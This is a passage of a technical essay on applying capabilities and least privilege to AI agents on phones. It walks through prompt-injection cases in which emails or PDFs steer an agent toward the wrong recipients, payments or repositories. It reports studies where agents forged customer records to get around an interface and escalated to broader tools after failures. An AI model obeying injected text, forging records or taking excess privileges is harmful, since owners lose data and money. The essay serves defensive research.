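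| Each program manages the rights it holds | Mostly no. The owner and the apps control access, though the agent can close a session |
| A caller must select the right it is using | No for ordinary calls. A session adds a choice, but only between broad consents |
| An object that receives calls can also make them | Only if the app also has permission to act as an agent |
| Passing on a right requires an existing connection | Partly. Rights to single items arrive in the reply to a call, but the agent cannot pass on its right to call a function |
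| New objects can have rights of their own | Only through rights to single items and functions tied to open screens |

An app function list is therefore closest to capabilities as rows, with a fixed set of broad rights like the POSIX flags. It keeps one important part of the object-capability model, since the agent can reach the app's data only through the app's own code. But Miller and colleagues argue that least privilege requires separate rights for new programs and for new objects. Android's function list provides none for new programs and only a few for new objects, so the agent's software would have to supply the rest.

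### Passing references instead of text

A redesigned phone could handle the noodle request much as the shell handles `cat`. Before the task starts, the owner picks Lisa's email from an ordinary search screen that the model cannot see. The phone creates a table for this task, with a read-only reference to the email as item 1 and an add-only reference to the shopping list as item 2. The model can then read item 1 and add "rice noodles" to item 2. A call to read item 7 fails because the table has no item 7. When the task ends, the phone discards the table.

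The model can no longer fetch the doctor's email, even if a stranger's instructions in Lisa's email tell it to. It can still add the noodles to the list, which the rule against combining the two functions would have prevented. But the owner has to find Lisa's email. For the model to find it instead, it would need a search function, which would give it some access to other emails. A search limited to emails from Lisa would be a compromise, but something other than the model would have to set the sender before the search begins.

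*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) tested a related design on systems that hold data for several customers. Software outside the model fixed which customer's records the agent could read and refused access to all others, whatever the model decided. The full experiment had 373 trials with eight model configurations. With the restricted interface, no call that named another customer succeeded. In 12 trials, however, the agent got around the interface and forged the record of which customer it was working for. These forgeries show why the reference has to be unforgeable as well as narrow. The paper's deployed system prevents them with cryptography, which the test system lacked.

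Relying on the model to refuse was much less predictable. Earlier GPT and Gemini configurations followed one type of malicious instruction in all 18 trials, while three versions of GPT-5.6 followed it in none of 15. The newer result is encouraging, but with only 15 trials, a true rate of following the instruction as high as 18 percent would still give about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures.

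### What the model has already read

In the object-capability model, a program needs a reference to use an object, but it can use any number or text it has or can work out. Miller and Shapiro count a private cryptographic key as this kind of data, because a key is only a large number. A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can copy anything it has read into an argument to any function that accepts free text.

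If the agent read the doctor's email earlier in the same conversation, withdrawing its reference to the mailbox does not stop the model from copying the text. Cassie's calculator was safe partly because Cassie controlled everything it started with. Similarly, an agent would need to start each task with a fresh conversation as well as a fresh table of references. Even then, the model could put Lisa's entire email on the shared list, including anything private she wrote below the recipe.

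Capabilities can leak in the same way if they appear as text in the model's conversation. In 1984, Boebert described an attack on a system with secret and less secret levels. A program at the lower level wrote a capability into shared memory as if it were data, and a program at the higher level read it and used it to write secrets where the lower level could read them. Miller and colleagues answer that most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so the attack fails. A model's conversation has no such separation. If the reference to Lisa's email were a secret web address that worked for anyone, the model could copy it onto the shopping list, and the housemate could open the email. "Item 1" is a safer reference because it can only be looked up in the table for that task.

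*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a general limit on what capabilities can do. Attenuation can stop an agent from sending data to a destination it has no right to use, or from giving a helper more rights than it has itself. But if the agent may use a destination that outsiders can observe, no capability check can prevent leaks to it without looking at the content or the amount of data. For example, a check that ignores the text of shopping list items must allow a sentence from an email if it allows "rice noodles". *Agent libOS* (2026), which builds an agent system around capabilities, accordingly checks the flow of information separately before it allows an operation.

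Another approach is to keep the text from the model. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs the agent receives a random handle of at least 128 bits in place of each protected value. Even with a million valid handles and a billion guesses, the chance of guessing one is less than one in 10²³. A handle works for a card number, which the agent only has to pass from one function to another, but not for Lisa's recipe, which the model has to read to find the ingredients.

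## The confused deputy: permitted calls with the wrong arguments

Most app functions take names and other text instead of references, and an agent often gets that text from something it has read, such as an email. The agent can then make a harmful call without exceeding its permissions. The standard example is much older than language models and involves a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can run.

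### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold customers time on its computers in the late 1970s. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote to a file called `(SYSX)STAT`, where it recorded which features of the programming language people used. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, including `(SYSX)BILL`, which held the billing information.

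Tymshare lost that information in four steps:

1. A customer ran the compiler and gave `(SYSX)BILL` as the name of the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had the home files license, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information.

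The compiler had permission to write to this file only because it needed to save statistics. Hardy calls it a confused deputy because it acted with rights from two sources, the customer and the license, and could not specify to the operating system which source's rights a request relied on.

The obvious fixes don't work. If the compiler rejected files in other directories, customers could not send their output where they wanted. If it rejected only files in SYSX, it would block people with legitimate access to them. If it rejected only `(SYSX)BILL`, other sensitive files would remain exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the license.

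Tymshare then added a system call that let a program state which of its two sources of rights it was using. This would have stopped the customer, but some programs soon needed more than two sources. Nobody saw an obvious way to extend the call to rights other than file access, either.

With capabilities, the compiler holds a reference to the statistics file, and the customer passes it a reference to the file for debugging output. The compiler writes the statistics through its own reference and the debugging output through the customer's. The customer cannot pass a reference to the billing file without having one, and typing the file's name does not provide one. The operating system no longer has to work out whose right applies, because the reference that identifies the file also grants the right to write to it.

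### From file names to recipients

Suppose the phone from the noodle example also has a function `sendMessage(recipient, text)`. The owner asks the agent to send Lisa's recipe to whoever is cooking on Friday, and the agent searches the mail to find out who that is. A stranger has sent an email saying that Friday's cook has a new phone number. If the agent uses that number, it sends the recipe to the stranger. The agent corresponds to the compiler, the stranger to the customer, and the phone number to the file name. Android allows the call because it checks only whether the agent's app has permission to call the function.

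A recipe matters little, but the same trick could work with the account number in a payment. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) describes a case at Meta in which a support assistant performed a series of permitted operations for an attacker who wanted to redirect a celebrity's recovery email. A human support worker might have found the request odd and refused.

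In the mailing-list discussion that Nicol started in August 2026, Miller described the confused deputy as "one of many forms of excess authority bug", in which a participant has more authority than anyone intended. The stranger has no permission to send messages from the owner's phone, but gains the authority to do so if the agent acts on the stranger's emails. Excess authority can also arise without an attacker, for example when the model mistakenly copies a sentence from the doctor's email onto the shared list.

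### What capabilities repair and what they leave

If the stranger's email asks the agent to attach the owner's tax return, capabilities help as they would have helped Tymshare. The stranger can name the file but cannot supply a reference to it, so an agent that accepts only references, and has none to the tax return, cannot attach it.

Capabilities help less with recipients. The stranger is entitled to receive messages at their own number, so they could legitimately hand out a reference to it. The agent's software could refuse references that arrive by email and accept only those the owner supplied, but the model would still have to choose among the owner's references.

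In *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list thread from July, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that capability systems cannot have this vulnerability. William Leslie replied that a programmer can still create it by putting the deputy's capabilities in a table and letting the client choose one. An agent with a table of numbered references comes close to this design. Suppose the owner asks it to thank Lisa for her recipe and to send the tax return to an accountant. The table then contains Lisa's email, the tax return, Lisa's address and the accountant's address. If someone has tampered with Lisa's email or taken over her account, text in the email could lead the model to send the tax return to her address. That call would use only genuine references that the owner supplied.

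Miller answered in the thread that a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities to pick out objects, but that many normal deputies would not meet this severe restriction. A language model does not meet it, because it picks an item by producing text, and everything it has read can influence that text. Miller added, though, that most ordinary deputies are not vulnerable. In an ordinary program, the programmer can fix which reference serves which purpose, as with the compiler's two files. Miller and colleagues had made a similar point in 2003, that removing ambient authority allows a deputy to keep each right tied to its purpose but does not guarantee that it will.

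For the agent, the software could split the owner's request into two tasks with separate tables. One would contain Lisa's email and address, and the other would contain the tax return and the accountant's address. If each task also started with a fresh conversation, the model could not send the tax return to Lisa. But the software would have to divide the request correctly before the model read any email.

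*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) shows formally that capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. It considers an attacker who wants to change certain memory locations. It defines a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for each of these locations, the attacker either has no influence on the final value or could have written that value directly.

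They prove that capabilities do not guarantee this. Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker supplies the location, as Tymshare's customer did. But the deputy may already have a reference to the right location, and the attacker may control the value it writes or which branch runs. In one of their examples, a privileged program uses the correct reference to a protected location but writes either 41 or 42 there, depending on a setting that the attacker can change.

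Capabilities would prevent all such attacks if privileged code never had a reference to a protected location, but Rajani and colleagues consider a language with this restriction useless for almost all practical purposes. They show that a system can prevent these attacks without the restriction if it tracks everything that has influenced each value. Such tracking also matters when data passes through several calls. The shopping list has the same weakness as their example, because the agent may hold a reference to the correct list while a stranger's email determines what it writes there.

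### Checking the tool but not its arguments

Another way to deal with wrong values is to check each one against a rule before the call runs. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for such checks in the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The June 2026 audit found that all three let developers restrict which tools an agent can call, but that none of them checks by default whether the argument values in a call are authorized.

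LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model names and run it with the arguments the model supplies. They may check that an account number is text, but they don't check whose account it is. Developers can add a human approval step themselves. Stripe's toolkit has a list of allowed actions and works with keys of limited scope, but within those limits it forwards the amount and customer the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may have further checks. An application built with any of these tools may also have its own checks.

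Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a program that checks each call in five stages:

1. **Scope.** The operator's policy must include the tool.
2. **Authorization.** Restricted arguments, such as an account to pay, must have values from an approved list.
3. **Money ceiling.** An amount must be a finite number from zero up to a set limit.
4. **Idempotency.** Some calls need a key from trusted software, which limits repeats of the same action.
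5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate blocks every call that has not passed all the other stages, including any that causes an error.

No language model takes part in these decisions, and the approved values must not come from one, even indirectly. If the model could add to the list of approved accounts, an email that misled it about whom to pay could also mislead it into approving the account.

In a simulated payment system, LangChain's default code ran a call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. ScopeGate blocked the same call. It also blocked 48 prepared attempts to get around it, using tricks such as lookalike characters and values of the wrong type. These tests had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, where the special value "not a number" passed the check on the amount. Mellafe Zuvic then had the model GLM-5.2 attack ScopeGate 40 times and told it why each blocked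 call had failed. ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorized calls the model produced and allowed two harmless ones. The other nine attempts were malformed.

In another scenario, the model Latam-GPT attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every one. In a separate control, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. Ten calls are too few to show how often it would obstruct real work, but the blocking results are fairly convincing because an account is either on the approved list or not, and a more persuasive email would not change ScopeGate's decision. The tests are mainly useful for finding programming errors like the one with "not a number".

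However, the operator has to know the acceptable values in advance. A phone's owner could list a landlord and a few regular payees, but not everyone they might want to write to. A value on the list can also be wrong for the task, as when the agent pays the landlord money that the owner owes the plumber. If both accounts are on the list and the amount is below the limit, ScopeGate allows the payment.

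### Values that the owner never typed

A stricter rule would accept only values that appear in the owner's request. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, October 2026), a study of Android agents, gives an idea of how much ordinary work this would prevent. Ahn and Lee examined the correct solutions to tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. Of 81 sensitive arguments, such as recipients and amounts, 44 appeared only in the material available to the agent, not in the user's request. With a narrower definition of "sensitive", the figure was 25 of 57.

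One task, for example, refers to the participants of an earlier meeting, whose names are in the calendar. The counts come from matching text and don't show where an agent would find each value. But people often ask for help because they don't want to look up a name or number. A practical check therefore has to accept some values from outside the request and needs a way to tell good sources from bad ones.

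### Limiting an agent by what it has read

Ordinary Android apps had a related problem long before Android had agents. *Permission Re-Delegation*, a 2011 paper by Felt, Wang and colleagues, surveyed 872 Android apps and found that 320 held sensitive permissions and also accepted messages from other apps. An app without a permission might therefore get an app that had it to act on its behalf. For example, any app could send the Settings app the same message that the buttons in Settings sent, and Settings would switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off. The researchers built attacks on 15 such weaknesses in five of the 16 apps that came with Android 2.2. They considered capabilities as a defense, but a poorly written app could still use its own capability instead of the requester's. Their alternative, IPC Inspection, reduced the receiving app's permissions to those it shared with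 the sender, and it prevented all the attacks they had built.

IPC Inspection did not reduce an app's permissions when the app received a reply to its own request, because too many apps would have stopped working. Felt and colleagues judged attacks through replies to be uncommon. Such attacks are the main danger for an agent, because a stranger's email reaches the model as a reply to `searchEmails`.

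Ahn and Lee tried a similar restriction on an agent, using a modified version of Android. Their agent acted through AppFunctions but read the screen through Android's accessibility interface. The system recorded which apps' content the agent had read in the past 60 seconds. If any of those apps was untrusted, the system blocked every function with side effects unless the user had confirmed the action.

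The test app, ChatApp, stored messages without sending them to anyone. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose the attacker's target in all ten trials, and another, Phi-3-mini, did so in all nine recorded trials. The monitor blocked every attack message, but it also blocked all 20 harmless messages that the test software sent after the agent had read the same untrusted content. In another trial, it blocked a clean task because the agent had read untrusted content for an earlier task less than a minute before.

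In a different configuration, the monitor allowed all ten harmless messages, but only because the test software had marked them as confirmed in advance. The experiment shows that a rule enforced outside the model can stop a call after the model has been misled, but not that the monitor can tell a harmful message from a harmless one. Five frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never chose the attacker's target in 49 to 59 trials each, so an assistant built on one of them might need this protection much less often.

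Trusting or distrusting a whole app is also too coarse for the noodle request. If the mail app is trusted, the stranger's email passes the check, and if it isn't, the owner has to confirm the noodle request.

### Which document did the text come from?

To treat two documents in the same app differently, the system has to identify which one each piece of text came from. Ahn and Lee tested this with WebView, which Android apps use to display web pages. They opened a page that contained a second page from another web origin, as a news article might contain an advertisement. For the text on both pages, the accessibility data included the app's name, the text's screen position and its role, "paragraph". The data also showed that one page was inside the other, but it didn't include the web origin of either.

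The browser had this information, since a script running in each page could report its own origin. The result was the same on unmodified Android with an older version of WebView. The study examined only certain fields in two versions, so there may be another way to recover the origin.

For their second prototype, Ahn and Lee modified a browser to label each piece of text with its origin. When a user selects some text, the operating system stores a copy with its origin and gives the agent a reference to it. A separate approval specifies the text, the recipient and the action. A call goes through only if the text comes from an approved origin and the user has authorized the action. Checking the origin isn't enough because the agent could still send text from a trusted website to the wrong person.

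In one test, two documents contained identical words, but only one had an approved origin. The system sent only the approved copy when the origin check was on, and sent both when it was off. A filter that checked only the words could not have told them apart. This design is close to Hardy's solution, since the agent uses a reference to select the text and cannot substitute other words. It is still a prototype. Each condition ran once, test software gave approval in place of a user, and nothing prevented another app from impersonating the browser.

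Ahn and Lee also ran 24 trials in which Qwen2.5-7B had to choose whether to share an approved paragraph or a disallowed one that contained an instruction to share it instead. The model never chose the disallowed paragraph, so the gate had no disallowed calls to block, and the trials are weak evidence that it works. The prompt also labeled the approved paragraph, which the real accessibility data would not do. In the earlier experiment, which had no such labels, the same model chose the attacker's target every time.

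### Checking where one argument came from

*AgentCap*, published in November 2026, checks the source of individual arguments instead of everything the agent has recently read. For each call, the agent names a tool, its arguments and a purpose from a fixed list. Ordinary code checks these against a policy and, if they pass, issues a signed token for that call. A gateway verifies the token before the call reaches the tool.

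In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment, and the agent must first have obtained permission to check the balance. These limits don't prevent a payment to the wrong recipient, because a thief needs only one payment and a misled model can still state an acceptable purpose, such as paying a bill. The policy therefore also marks the recipient as a "bound" argument. *AgentCap* tracks which values appear in trusted material, such as the user's request and selected data fields, and which appear in untrusted material, such as the free text of a document. If the recipient appears only in untrusted material, *AgentCap* blocks the payment.

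The evaluation used 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of prompt injection:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Fall in completed tasks when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 percentage points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
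| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

*AgentCap* also compares these results with Progent, a system in which the language model writes the policy for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, about the same share of attacks succeeded against both. But the agent completed 78 percent of ordinary tasks with AgentCap and 68 percent with Progent, whose policies often blocked legitimate values that the model had not predicted.

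Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o aimed only to change the agent's written reply, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. In others, the policy had not marked the relevant argument as bound or had not labeled the field that contained the attacker's value. The researchers wrote the policies by hand from descriptions of the tools and tasks, and finalized them before the evaluation. The developer of a phone assistant does not know in advance what owners will ask for, so that developer's policies would probably fit the tasks less well. Each result comes from a single run, and none of the attackers adapted their methods to AgentCap.

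The noodle request is difficult even for this kind of check, because the ingredients appear only in Lisa's email. If the policy marks the shopping list items as bound and treats email text as untrusted, AgentCap blocks the ingredients. If the policy trusts email text or leaves the items unbound, the agent can add the ingredients, but it can also add the sentence from the doctor's email. AgentCap can also forbid an agent from holding tokens for both tools at once, but that would block the noodle request too, as would any rule against combining the two functions. Even if the doctor's email is trustworthy, checking whether a value comes from a trusted source does not determine whether the housemate should see it.

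## Choosing the fewest functions a task needs

Least privilege, like the hand-written policies of *AgentCap*, assumes that someone knows what the job requires. On a phone, the user may describe the job in a sentence such as "put my dentist appointment in the calendar".

Suppose the details of the appointment are in an email. The agent then needs `searchEmails` and a calendar function such as `createEvent(title, time, guests)`. A person can work this out in a few seconds, but the phone would have to do it for every request, and in this one the owner does not mention email.

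### What does the job require?

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an Android developer chooses permissions for an app with a fixed set of tasks, and that an analyst can read the app's code to see whether it needs them. An agent's task has no developer and no fixed code. The paper gives the example of the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a service where programmers store code and discuss problems). The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to the site.

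If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs write access. Its software could clear the conversation and work out a new limit, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the software keeps the conversation, it has to work out the new limit from material that includes text from strangers.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how well models can predict permissions from the wording of a task. The dataset contained 600 requests to agents at an invented company, each labeled with the permissions it needs from a set of 15. On 100 requests held out for testing, a small model trained for this job granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23 percent of cases and withheld a necessary one in 21 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission in 11 percent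 of cases but granted an unnecessary one in 42 percent.

Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10 percent of tasks, and neither model met this target at any setting. The predictions were still far better than a fixed list for each department. The department lists removed 28 percent of the risk-weighted access agents would otherwise have had, and adding the small model's predictions raised this to 84 percent, including permissions the model was wrong to remove.

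Making a model stricter does not solve the problem, because it can choose functions a task doesn't need and leave out ones it does need on the same task. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, report the same pattern from AuthBench, a test of frontier models. *Trust Is Not a Score* concludes from such results that authority cannot be reduced to a single scale from cautious to permissive.

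Some needs become clear only after the agent has started the task. It might read in the dentist's email that the appointment has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, and then it has to change an existing calendar entry instead of adding one. Nobody could have predicted this from the owner's sentence. The only evidence for the new need is the text of an email, which an attacker could also have written.

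*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes that an agent start with a small set of rights and borrow more within an outer limit set by its owner. In its example settings, the agent can borrow a right to read for up to 60 minutes and a right to write for up to 20. The agent also sees a price for each right, which rises with the power of the right and with repeated requests. If it runs out of budget, it loses all the rights it has borrowed. The paper offers a design and a worked simulation, and it is still an open question whether models would respond sensibly to the prices.

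A simpler approach is to give the agent several suitable tools and trust it to pick the weakest. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 scenarios, each with three weaker and three stronger tools. Every tool could complete the task, but the weaker ones sometimes returned temporary faults such as connection errors. Six of the eleven models used a stronger tool in more than 30 percent of scenarios while a suitable weaker one was still available.

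The better models stayed below 10 percent, but failures affected them too. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Newer models may do better, but if a calendar function fails because of a bad connection, an agent could still respond by trying a much broader function, even though the task needs it no more than before.

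### One request under four limits

Software can set a limit for the whole device, for a session such as one conversation, for a task, or for each step. For the dentist request, the difference is as follows:

| Limit set for | What the agent can call | What it could still do wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The device | Every function the owner has ever allowed, including payments | Follow an instruction in the email to send money |
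| The session | Mail and calendar functions until the conversation ends | Use the same functions during a later, unrelated request |
| The task | `searchEmails` and `createEvent` until the entry exists | Search for other private mail after reading the dentist's email |
| The step | `searchEmails` first, then only `createEvent` | Put the wrong text or guests in the calendar entry |

A session limit is weaker when the owner gives lasting approval early on. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studies cases in which the agent later reuses such an approval with different arguments. For example, if an owner lets the agent add a haircut to a private calendar, a coarse permission system would also let the agent use that approval an hour later to invite an outsider to a meeting.

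A step limit is the tightest of the four. By the time the model reads a malicious email, the agent can no longer search the mailbox, which an attacker would want it to do. But any other emails returned by the first search are already in the conversation, and the model can copy them into the calendar entry. A step limit also needs the most accurate prediction. If the agent opens the wrong email and has to search again, the software must either restore the search function or let the task fail.

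### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from OAuth instead of predicting permissions from the owner's sentence. OAuth is a common standard that lets one program use an account on another service without knowing the password. Services that use it divide access into scopes, each covering certain methods, such as listing or deleting messages.

MiniScope rebuilds a hierarchy from these lists of methods. It places a scope below any larger scope that includes all of its methods. The names of scopes don't reliably show this order. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the scope for reading public events, but it covers fewer methods.

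MiniScope then looks for the set of scopes that covers every call in the agent's plan with the smallest total number of methods, added up scope by scope. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can allow more methods than necessary. Suppose a plan needs methods A and B. One scope covers A and one other method, another covers B and two others, and a third covers A, B and two others. Separate choices would allow five methods, while the third scope alone allows four. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods fall under more than one branch of the hierarchy. MiniScope finds the best combination with integer linear programming, a standard method for optimizing yes-or-no choices.

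If the plan needs new scopes, MiniScope asks the owner, with choices familiar from phones: always allow, allow once, allow for this session, or don't allow. Ordinary code then checks each call against the granted scopes. It attaches the real account credentials only to calls that pass, so the agent never has the credentials.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It added 1 to 6 percent to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the smallest sufficient set for 70 to 83 percent of requests and open models for 20 to 34 percent. The same method found products that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only the ability to read mail, which required 32 methods, but it requested scopes that covered 50 methods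 and let it change and delete mail.

The burden on the owner is less certain. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation for 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on the type of user. The users were simulated with fixed rules and a language model, and real people might approve requests without reading them. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege*, users of the company's coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably legitimate, so this isn't the rate of mistaken approvals, but a system that relies on refusals needs people to notice the rare bad request.

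MiniScope requests scopes based on the agent's plan, which injected text can change. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an email about a film night with an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope prompts the owner for full access to Gmail, which the owner can refuse. If the owner has already chosen "always allow" for that scope, no prompt appears. MiniScope also does not stop injected text from causing a different call within a granted scope, or the same call with different arguments. For the dentist request, the owner would approve a scope for reading mail, which covers the whole mailbox, and one for writing to the calendar, which may also cover deleting entries.

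### Hiding dangerous tools until the task needs them

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, from June 2026, describes risk-aware causal gating, a method that sets a new limit on the model's tools at each step. Every tool has a contract listing the facts that must hold before it runs, the facts it produces, its level of risk, and any approval it needs. Before each step, the software searches for a chain of tools that leads from the current facts to the goal. The model then sees only the tools that could come next in that chain.

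For example, to answer an email from Dana about a budget, the agent must search for the email, read it, write a draft and send it. The agent can't see the sending tool until an earlier step has confirmed the recipient. If the task is only to summarize the email, no sequence of steps that reaches the goal includes sending, so the agent never sees that tool.

When several chains lead to the goal, the software compares their scores:

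score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A tool that only reads has a risk of 0, a reversible change has a risk of 1, and an irreversible or externally visible action has a risk of 4. The multiplier λ determines how strongly the software avoids risk. At the default value of 2, a single irreversible step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software would choose a chain of up to eight read-only steps instead.

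The researchers tested the method on 182 tasks with 100 tools. When the agent could see all the tools, 26 of them could change something at each step, compared with an average of 0.18 under gating. The researchers tested injected instructions with a simple program that always obeyed an attacker if the necessary tool was visible. The attacks succeeded every time with all tools visible, 25 percent of the time when the software considered only which tools were useful, and never under gating. In tests with seven language models, the success rate also fell from 25 percent to zero, and the models completed every task that required the dangerous tool.

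The figure is 25 percent for every model because 20 of the 80 relevant tasks were designed to contain a dangerous shortcut. The zero is almost guaranteed, because a model cannot call a tool that the software has removed. The zero is good evidence that the gate works as designed, but not that someone could write correct contracts for thousands of real apps.

Most of the limit comes from these contracts and risk levels, which people write in advance. Two people labeled the tools independently and chose the higher risk level where they disagreed. The test also supplied each task's starting facts and goal in a form the software could use directly, so it did not test the step of turning a request like "put my dentist appointment in the calendar" into a precise goal.

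Injected text cannot change a contract, but it can get past it if it can forge an approval. When the researchers allowed forged approvals, attacks again succeeded 25 percent of the time. They therefore require approvals to come from trusted steps, such as a confirmation by the user. Their own test defines trusted steps loosely, since its tool for reading an email also establishes approval to delete that email, even though a user who opens an email has not agreed to delete it.

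For the dentist request, the gate would show the search tool, then the reading tool, and finally the calendar tool. It would not check whether the agent enters the right time or guests.

### IntentCap: a separate source for each part of a grant

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, describe IntentCap, a prototype published in September 2026 that does check such values. It issues a short-lived grant, or lease, for a particular operation on a particular object. Each part of the lease must come from one of four sources:

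- The user's request supplies the goal, the selected objects, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as a written procedure for making reports, supply the steps.
- The tool's schema, its formal description, supplies the function and the form of its arguments.
- The runtime environment, which includes documents and the results of earlier calls, supplies observed values.

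A language model proposes the lease, and ordinary code accepts it only if every part came from the right source and the lease allows nothing beyond what the user authorized. A subtask's lease must be narrower than that of the task that started it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and report the results in a named code repository. The report can include text from the PDFs, but the repository's name must come from the user's request. If hidden text in a PDF names an attacker's repository as the destination and the model proposes it, the checker refuses the call because the user didn't name that repository. The rule also catches ordinary mistakes, such as the model taking a table heading for the repository's name.

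In the dentist request, the agent could take the appointment time from the email, but the guests would count as destinations, so they would have to come from the owner. A malicious email could then make the agent enter the wrong time but could not add a stranger to the guest list.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. In a separate test, it allowed all 3,813 harmless actions. When they treated the four sources as one trusted source, the checker accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events that it should have refused. This is fairly strong evidence that keeping the sources separate accounts for most of the correct refusals. Replaying prepared events is an easier test than facing an attacker who can adapt, and Zheng and colleagues leave live attacks, speed, and attacks on the labeling of sources to future work.

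In IntentCap, the user sets the outer limit, and the model may only narrow it. Injected text can influence the model's proposal but cannot give the agent a new destination, if the software labels the text correctly. If the user pastes a document into the request, the prototype does not let the document supply destinations or approvals.

The prototype determines what the user has authorized from structured entries, such as selected files and named destinations, and a spoken sentence contains few of these. If the user says "invite everyone in the email thread", the guests' addresses appear only in the emails. The user would need to authorize the software to take the guest list from the thread, and anyone who could add an address to the thread could still affect who is invited.

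### Harm inside the task

All three methods are meant to remove access that a task does not need, but some tasks need dangerous access. If the owner asks the agent to clear old entries from the calendar, the smallest sufficient list includes a function that deletes entries. The agent can then delete next week's hospital appointment, because the function, the app and the task are all permitted. Even with carefully chosen functions, an agent that manages records can usually ruin them.

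This is consistent with least privilege, which is meant only to reduce the damage from an error or attack. The agent in the calendar example cannot read mail or send money, so the worst outcome is the loss of the calendar. The same mistake could do much more damage if the agent had access to every function on the phone.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured this reduction separately from the model's behavior. Five small open models worked on 128 scenarios in which retrieved text contained malicious instructions. Each time a model chose an action, the test software sent the same request to a service twice, once under broad permissions and once under permissions limited to the task. The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. The service carried out 1,649 of them under the broad permissions and none under the narrow ones. The narrow permissions blocked no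 request that the task allowed.

The models were just as misled in both conditions, so the narrow permissions limited the consequences without making the models safer. Hagverdiyev wrote the correct limits for each task by hand and counted an action as harmful only if it fell outside them, so damage to a file the agent was supposed to edit would not count.

Limiting a function's arguments can prevent some of the remaining harm. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish permission to use a transfer function from permission for one operation, such as sending $100 to Bob. In their system, each service works out from the user's request which call it should expect. If the user asks to pay someone a quarter of their bank balance and the balance is $400, the service accepts a $100 payment to the right account and asks the user about any other payment. In their test, the system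 accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls.

This works because the request determines the correct amount, even if someone has to look up the balance first. Sharma and colleagues assume that requests are unambiguous, but "Clear the old entries from my calendar" is ambiguous. The owner may want to keep old medical appointments, and a service cannot derive a preference that the owner never expressed.

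Whether an agent uses only the permitted functions that a task needs depends largely on the model. Tu and Tu trained a small open model with rewards for finishing tasks without unnecessary access or changes. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts it completed safely rose from 64 to 98 percent. This was the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run again reached 98 percent, while the other two reached about 86 percent. Tu and Tu present the training as an addition to permission checks, not a replacement.

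A developer can also make mistakes easier to repair, for example by having the calendar function keep deleted entries in a bin for 30 days. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* notes that its time limits restrict how long an agent holds a right but not what the agent does with it. An agent can disclose a secret in seconds. The paper therefore recommends that owners either forbid irreversible actions or approve each one separately.

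### When the task needs both functions

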